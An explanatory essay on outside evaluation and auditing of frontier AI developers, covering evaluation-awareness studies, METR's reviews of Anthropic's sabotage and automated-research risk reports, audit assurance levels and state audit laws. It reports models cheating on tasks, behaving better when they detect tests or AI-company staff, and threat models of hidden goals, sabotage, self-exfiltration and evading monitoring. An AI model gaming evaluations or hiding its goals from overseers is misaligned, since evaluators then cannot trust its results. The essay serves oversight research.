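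peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used one unusually obvious trap.

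OpenAI got results that seem to conflict with these. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its performance, and telling it something false lowered it.

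The two studies may agree more than they appear to. peralice's sentence mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the purpose of the test. If models respond mainly to cues about what an evaluator wants, a test can make them look either safer or more dangerous than they are. Evaluators would then be unable to correct the scores by adjusting them all downwards.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the user's identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave AI company employees more cautious answers and reasoned for longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Outside evaluators are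 often well-known researchers, so they should at least repeat some tests under ordinary identities.

Chiodo would sample what models do when they don't detect that they're being observed. Steinhardt objects that checking random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an evaluator would want real conversations to check whether tests are realistic, and tests to look for failures that haven't happened yet.

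### Researchers without an invitation

Ordinary users can test a released model without signing an agreement, and they can publish without the company's approval. But a company's terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and many safety tests involve such attempts. The company can suspend a researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under laws against hacking or breaking digital locks.

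In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbors". Companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. The promises would therefore apply only to people who follow rules, such as reporting what they find and leaving other users' data alone.

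Legal protection for outside researchers has advanced only in part, and it still depends largely on whose model they test. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law on digital locks, because it thought that law wasn't researchers' main obstacle. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who get access under it and follow certain rules. They also can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers.

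Even a protected researcher may not know whom to tell. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, whoever discovers it has to find five reporting channels, and some companies accept reports only about conventional security flaws. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept a wider range of flaws, and a central body to pass each report to every affected developer. Software security has had a coordination centre like this since 1988. It handles some AI vulnerabilities, but bad advice to a suicidal user, for example, isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

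### What developers consider good practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes three uses for outside evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can check the company's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods. They can test the model with different methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

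The forum acknowledges that to repeat a company's test, evaluators need nearly the same model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to get. It adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards. The forum also accepts that safety training is often shallow and leaves harmful abilities accessible, which is a good argument for letting evaluators fine-tune models.

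But its description of "third-party" work is broad enough to include open-ended assessments by employees, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine. This internal review is useful, but the reviewers still depend on the company for their salaries, so the public can't treat their conclusions as an outsider's.

The forum also favors much narrower access than Casper and colleagues do. It would give evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. This limit makes sense for a dangerous recipe or a trade secret with no bearing on safety. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and an evaluator who doesn't know that an internal test exists can't ask for its results.

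## Outside review of a company's risk report

Deciding whether a model is safe enough takes an argument based on test results, because the results alone don't settle the question. Some companies publish this argument as a risk report, in which they estimate how much danger their models pose and explain why they consider that danger acceptable. Outsiders who read such a report, question the company and publish their criticisms act much like referees of a journal article.

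METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed risk reports for Anthropic several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a trial of the procedure and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### How the procedure differs from a journal's

| Step | Journal | METR's reviews of Anthropic in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | The editor chooses | The company chooses |
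| Material | The manuscript, rarely with raw data | The report with nothing blacked out, other internal documents and answers to questions |
| Timing | Usually before publication | After the company has released the model |
| Verdict | A recommendation to accept, revise or reject | A grade for each claim |
| Publication of the review | Often none | In full, unless the company redacts or vetoes it |
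| Effect of a negative verdict | The journal can refuse the paper | None that binds the company |

Anthropic has since given up some control over the choice of reviewer. On 29 April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires a review only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company also considers its public report "significantly redacted". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

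A company that picks its own reviewer could pick a lenient one, or stop inviting a harsh one. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since METR criticised Anthropic's reports quite severely in the spring and got much deeper access in the autumn. But nothing in the procedure would prevent another company from choosing reviewers this way.

The veto is the oddest feature by a journal's standards, because it lets the author suppress the referee's report. Anthropic never used the veto. The company also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

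### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model might take on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company and operating independently. Anthropic also made four general claims about why sabotage was unlikely.

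METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded the version that Anthropic shared on 11 February, and a second review graded a revised version from 3 March. METR called an issue "significant" if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the main conclusion, and "critical" if it made METR reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
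|---|---|---|
| Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals | Significant issues in February, sufficient in March | Mostly agreed in February, agreed in March |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 is too limited in covert reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily | Significant issues | Agreed |

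METR was uncertain about hidden goals partly because of evaluation awareness, which also makes the clean test results less reassuring. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed how much this changed the model's behaviour. The model had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's tests did not catch. METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the two counts came from different software and checks.

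METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it before a release. METR said it would have been less confident without this evidence, so the same review would have been less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued mainly in the first version that reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, although such goals could also arise earlier in training.

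Six days is long enough to repair an argument but not to run many new experiments, and most of the serious objections that remained required new evidence. METR wanted Anthropic to find out how often the model recognised tests, and to try training it to hide its reasoning to see how well it could. METR could only recommend these experiments, whereas a journal editor can hold a paper back until such work is done.

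METR privately asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers were often useful. Some resolved METR's objections. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but it told METR that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This left METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

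METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It judged that publishing them would do the company some harm without helping the public much, though it thought part of one passage could safely be published. This check helps readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether the missing text matters. Journal referees don't do it, because journals don't normally publish redacted papers.

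METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March. At that point it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the 3 March version, so the second review described a document that readers did not yet have.

### A survey of 16 employees

A section of Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 covered automated research, the risk that a model could do dangerous research and development without people. Anthropic concluded that such a catastrophe was very unlikely because Opus 4.6 could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy to show this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

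In the published result, none of the 16 respondents believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, five had at first answered differently: three had called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

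Anthropic supplied the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so 16 such answers can't establish that a risk is very low.

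The wording may also have encouraged low answers. One table asked employees about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, so any changes of mind were likely to make the model look less capable. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries.

METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain revisions. The main difference concerned one employee, whom Anthropic had counted among those who thought the model fell short even though this person had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR had repeated the mistake in March, before it saw the details, when it wrote that this employee and four others had all changed their answers.

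The expected correction removed one significant issue, and METR also dropped a minor one. In both versions, METR found the argument's evidence inadequate and said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR (2026) published both documents on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original review.

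A journal referee who agreed with a paper's conclusion but found its argument inadequate should recommend rejection or major revision, since a paper has to support its own conclusion. METR grades the argument and the conclusion separately, which is more informative, but a company can quote the agreement and leave out the criticism.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. It argued that AI progress could become dramatically faster even if people still did essential work. For example, people might choose the direction of research while AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results.

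METR published its review about two months after receiving the first documents, which is fast for a journal but slow for the AI industry. By the time it finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August report and the early warning threshold

Partial automation became the main issue in Anthropic's next report, a 186-page document published on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was noticeably less sure of it, partly because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

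METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had extensive additional data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research.

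These two judgements are consistent. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, because a company that waits until the danger is obvious loses most of its time to prepare.

The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

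Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a summary of its best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could notice the omission because it had both versions of the report, while readers of the public version could not.

Anthropic's own position changed quickly that autumn. On 2 November, it told investors in a securities filing that it might soon reach its threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. Yang (2026) reported this in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* on the Chinese news site DoNews. METR's review followed three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

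On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its amended securities filing, the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Either an observed or an expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold.

METR's criticism was about the models Anthropic had in July, but Anthropic's announcement was about models it had yet to build. The company therefore accepted that the threshold applied without accepting that its August report had been wrong. If METR's suspicion is right, the warning came almost four months late.

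The timing suggests that METR had some influence on the announcement, but it is hard to know how much. Anthropic had already told investors that the threshold was near, and its staff were looking at much the same data. But they must have read METR's review before 5 November in order to redact it, so even the filing of 2 November could reflect METR's criticism.

Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could at least say when the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

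### Reviewers with only public documents

Most people who want to scrutinise a company's safety claims have no such arrangement. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, used public documents for its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The team compared the two models' system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

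The team could not have tested the models, because a US export control order had barred foreigners from using them and Anthropic had responded by shutting them down for everyone.

The comparison still showed that Mythos 5 had become worse in several ways. In tests included in the card, the UK AI Security Institute found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and the model handled the risk of self-harm less well. Anthropic had disclosed all this, but Simula thought it had done so quietly, under a reassuring headline. A sevenfold increase is much more serious from 5% than from 0.1%, but either way a reader would expect to see it near the top.

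The team compared successive cards and noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions in its training data. It also criticised a background safeguard that lowered performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. But Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about such contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. METR's reviews could not have compared the companies' disclosures, because METR examined one company's argument, not its rivals' reports.

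Reviewers who work only from public documents also need no permission, nobody can veto their conclusions, and any reader can check their quotations. But they can't go beyond what the document says. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest test results because the results depended on internal software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers don't get. A reviewer in METR's position can ask about such a result and sometimes learn that it is wrong, as happened with the side-task experiments.

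### Evidence that nobody gathered

Even a reviewer with private access is mostly reading what the company has chosen to measure. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the company checks a random 10% of sessions and always recognises misbehaviour when it sees it, the chance of catching a model that misbehaves in $k$ sessions is

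$$1-0.9^{k}$$

The chance that monitoring catches at least one bad session is 10% if there is one, 52% if there are seven, and above 90% only if there are at least 22. A reviewer who reads that monitoring found nothing serious can calculate these probabilities, but can't find out what happened in the sessions that weren't monitored.

The company may also be mistaken about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers could not have found the gap by reading a report written before Anthropic knew about it. They would have had to test the filter or inspect its records. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report because it lacked the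 expertise.

Reviewers also depend on the company's honesty. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have described an experiment selectively or left one out. Anthropic admitted embarrassing faults, which is evidence of good faith, but other companies may be less forthcoming.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Whether an issue is "significant" or "critical" is therefore a matter of expert judgement, and another competent team might judge it differently.

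The testable predictions METR requested would help with part of this. If Anthropic had named specific long tasks that it believed Opus 4.6 could not complete, METR could have given the model those tasks. Repeated failures after a serious attempt to elicit the model's best performance would have been better evidence than the opinions of 16 employees.

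## Audits of AI companies and levels of assurance

A reviewer of a risk report works mainly from what the company has written and must take many of its answers on trust. An auditor checks those answers against the company's records and judges whether the company meets a standard, which may be a law or its own safety policy. The audit can cover the whole organisation, including who may run a model and who approves its release. The auditor then gives an opinion and says how much confidence readers should have in it.

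### One claim, from request to finding

Suppose a company states in its safety policy that it logs every internal use of its newest model. Employees and automated agents may use a model for weeks before the public does, and without logs nobody could reconstruct what it did. Outsiders can't tell from testing the model whether the logs are complete.

The auditor first gets the company to agree that "use" in the claim includes automated jobs as well as employees' chats. The auditor then asks for the logging policy, a list of every server that can run the model, and three months of records showing which jobs ran on which chips.

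The auditor picks 300 jobs at random from the chip records, which a different team keeps, and looks for each job's log, because checking that existing log entries are real would not reveal missing ones. Three jobs, or 1%, have no log. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so if the company ran 100,000 jobs in that period, probably between 200 and 2,900 of them have no log.

The auditor also compares total hours. The chips spent 2 million hours running the model, but the logged jobs account for only 1.94 million. So 3% of the hours are unlogged, compared with 1% of the sampled jobs, which suggests that the unlogged jobs ran longer than average.

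The auditor learns from interviews that the three jobs have no logs because the engineers who ran them used a debugging tool that bypasses the logging system. The engineers all belong to a team that tests early checkpoints, and their manager had thought the tool kept logs. The auditor checks 50 more of the team's jobs and finds that 41 have no logs.

The company can correct factual errors in the draft report, but it can't change the auditor's conclusion. The claim is false because one team's tool bypassed the logs for at least three months. The 1% gap matters because these checkpoints had not yet had safety training, which made their use especially important to record. The auditor recommends closing the gap and warns that the finding will lapse if the company adds another way to run the model.

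The auditor still relied on the company for the list of servers. If managers had left a data centre off the list and its chips out of the records, this procedure would not have revealed the omission.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for AI companies. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they may benefit if the proposal is adopted.

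The proposal applies to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available, and mainly to those that keep their models' weights private. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The audits would not cover broader effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

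Brundage and colleagues insist on auditing whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a version with far more permissions. The company may also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service but leave the model's weights where a thief can copy them. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, for example when software splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

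Auditors would therefore look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, just as the chip records revealed the unlogged jobs.

### The four assurance levels

Audits differ greatly in how much they can rule out. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week check from a multi-year investigation.

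| Level | Duration | Access | How auditors might check the logging claim | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Read the policy and interview the people responsible | Gaps between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff in many departments | Compare sampled jobs with the logs, as in the example | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
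| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All model internals, and any process or decision | Monitor internal use as it happens | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Inspect hardware for hidden use, on the assumption that managers may be lying | New methods of evasion, and chips altered before delivery |

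They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. A leading company might be defined as one that has produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though these figures are very uncertain.

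Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. METR had much deeper access for its autumn 2026 study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but the study covered only one question, and an AAL-2 audit must also cover the company's practices more broadly.

An assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily misread "AAL-3" as a safety rating, so an auditor should always publish the audit's conclusion next to the level.

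The levels also combine several things that can vary separately. An auditor might get every detail of a model but hardly any access to the people who decide when to release it. Rating that audit AAL-3 would hide its weakness on governance, while rating it AAL-1 would understate what it found out about the model. It would probably work better to give each conclusion its own level.

### What the highest levels would need

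In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, because much of the necessary technology has never run on a full-scale commercial model.

The main difficulty is proving that nothing is missing. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and auditors can account for 99% of their time. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which provide 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. DeepSeek used about 142,000 chip-hours to train R1 from its base model, so the company could hide a project 76 times that size in the unexplained time. An employee could also copy a model's weights onto a portable drive, which would hardly show up in computing records.

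Deeper access also creates a problem familiar from arms control, because the information that would reassure outsiders is often what a rival or an enemy most wants. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computation for practical use at scale. Researchers have also tested secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluators and the test questions from the company, but only with small systems.

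Simpler measures may help sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying employees who report hidden projects, and placing auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

### Financial audit and its failures

Financial auditors have long examined confidential records and published conclusions that outsiders rely on. In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares must have independent accountants audit their annual accounts. The auditors offer "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to influence an investor. Auditors have never promised that an audit rules out fraud, though many people think it does.

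The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it could have lost both fees by giving an honest but damaging opinion. Andersen also had to audit arrangements that its own consultants had helped design.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and auditors who follow a checklist without asking whether the accounts make sense.

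Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee without checking directly with the bank that supposedly held much of the money. An auditor who accepts an AI company's own list of its servers takes a similar risk.

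### When the audited company pays

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative. In some randomly chosen factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and that the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, payment may account for only part of the improvement. A smokestack reading is also much easier to check than an opinion on AI safety. Still, the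 study is unusually direct evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they audit stops choosing and paying them.

No similar fund exists yet for AI. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argued that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by assessors the companies choose.

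Some financial safeguards would be easy to adopt, such as a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit. Others would be harder because the industry is small. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. If an AI audit firm earned the same from each client and did no other work, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and more than ten to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could add smaller AI companies as clients, or governments could accept a higher limit and inspect the firm more closely.

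Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies used to work for them and still own shares, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would let such people do narrow technical work on an audit if they disclose their holdings, but would not let them lead it. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce.

### Too few standards and too few auditors

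Accountants have detailed rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue, but an AI auditor who finds that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests has no comparable rule on whether 95% is enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria in enough detail. There is also no agreement on how much a model must change before an old audit stops applying, and developers may change their models many times between annual audits.

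Existing standards cover only parts of the problem. AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations, sets conditions for evaluators' independence and access, but doesn't define when a model is safe enough. In October 2026 the professional body for American accountants (AICPA) and an AI insurance company announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification could help a bank choose a customer-service agent, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer.

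Good AI auditors are also scarce, because they need to understand models, computer security and corporate record-keeping, and few people know all three. Brundage and colleagues propose combining specialists from several organisations under one lead auditor and training academics to join them. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of good auditors, companies will probably get audits from people who can fill in a form without knowing what problems to look for.

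The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company might pass a shallow audit and cite it in court as proof that it had been careful. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and oppose giving companies broad legal protection in return for weak audits.

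### What the law requires in December 2026

No rule in the table below obliges a company to hire an outside auditor before 2028.

| Rule | Outside assessment | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts | Whether to do the required testing itself or hire outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it should have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions | Whether to sign, and which evaluators to use |
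| California, SB 53 | Large developers must report how far outside evaluators were involved | Whether to involve any |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | Whether to involve any |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers must get an independent audit every year, from January 2028 | Which auditor to hire, and most of what its safety framework says |

Under the EU code, a company may skip external tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also fail to find evaluators because it offers them bad terms.

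A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires developers to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators "(if any)", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

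The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over $10^{26}$ operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the methods used, any material failures to comply and the developer's internal controls.

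The main weakness of the Illinois audits is the standard they apply. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it sets its own danger thresholds, so an auditor might confirm that a company has followed a lax policy. The act requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI safety. It doesn't require them to test any models, so an audit could examine a company's management in depth without revealing much about its technology.

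The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks and public reports, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not cover developers' duty to report serious incidents, which is in another section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, but the act's wording is narrower.

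The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials generally get a redacted copy too, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the redactions are fair. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, roughly the lowest estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company that skipped its audit might therefore lose no money the first time, though it would attract bad publicity and face up to $3 million for each later violation.

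California is trying to increase the supply of auditors. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reports. One, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations. The other, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, a campaign group, advised lawmakers on these measures. A register could keep out incompetent auditors, but California will need to define "audit" carefully so that the register doesn't also keep out academics who test models.

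### The case for power to block a release

An Illinois auditor can report that a company broke its rules but can't stop it from releasing a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal system in which the government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

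Amodei had supported only transparency laws because he thought rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities showed that at least one of those dangers had arrived. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He also wants protection against political favouritism, which would be essential because officials with this power could punish a company they disliked.

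Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration. But before the 737 MAX crashes, the agency let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. In surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this certification work felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

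Another objection is that such rules protect large companies from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" that hurt start-ups. Anthropic would find the rules easier to follow than a new competitor would, and would probably have more influence over their details.

This objection is weak if it concerns only the direct cost of an audit. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each perform $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Newer chips reduce the figure, but even if training cost only $30 million, a $600,000 audit would add 2%.

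Delays hurt small companies more than large ones. If testing takes two months, a large developer can keep selling its older models, while a start-up waiting to release its first product has no income. The government could reduce this disadvantage by setting deadlines for testers and letting companies submit models before training ends. It could also keep established companies from controlling the committees that write the tests.

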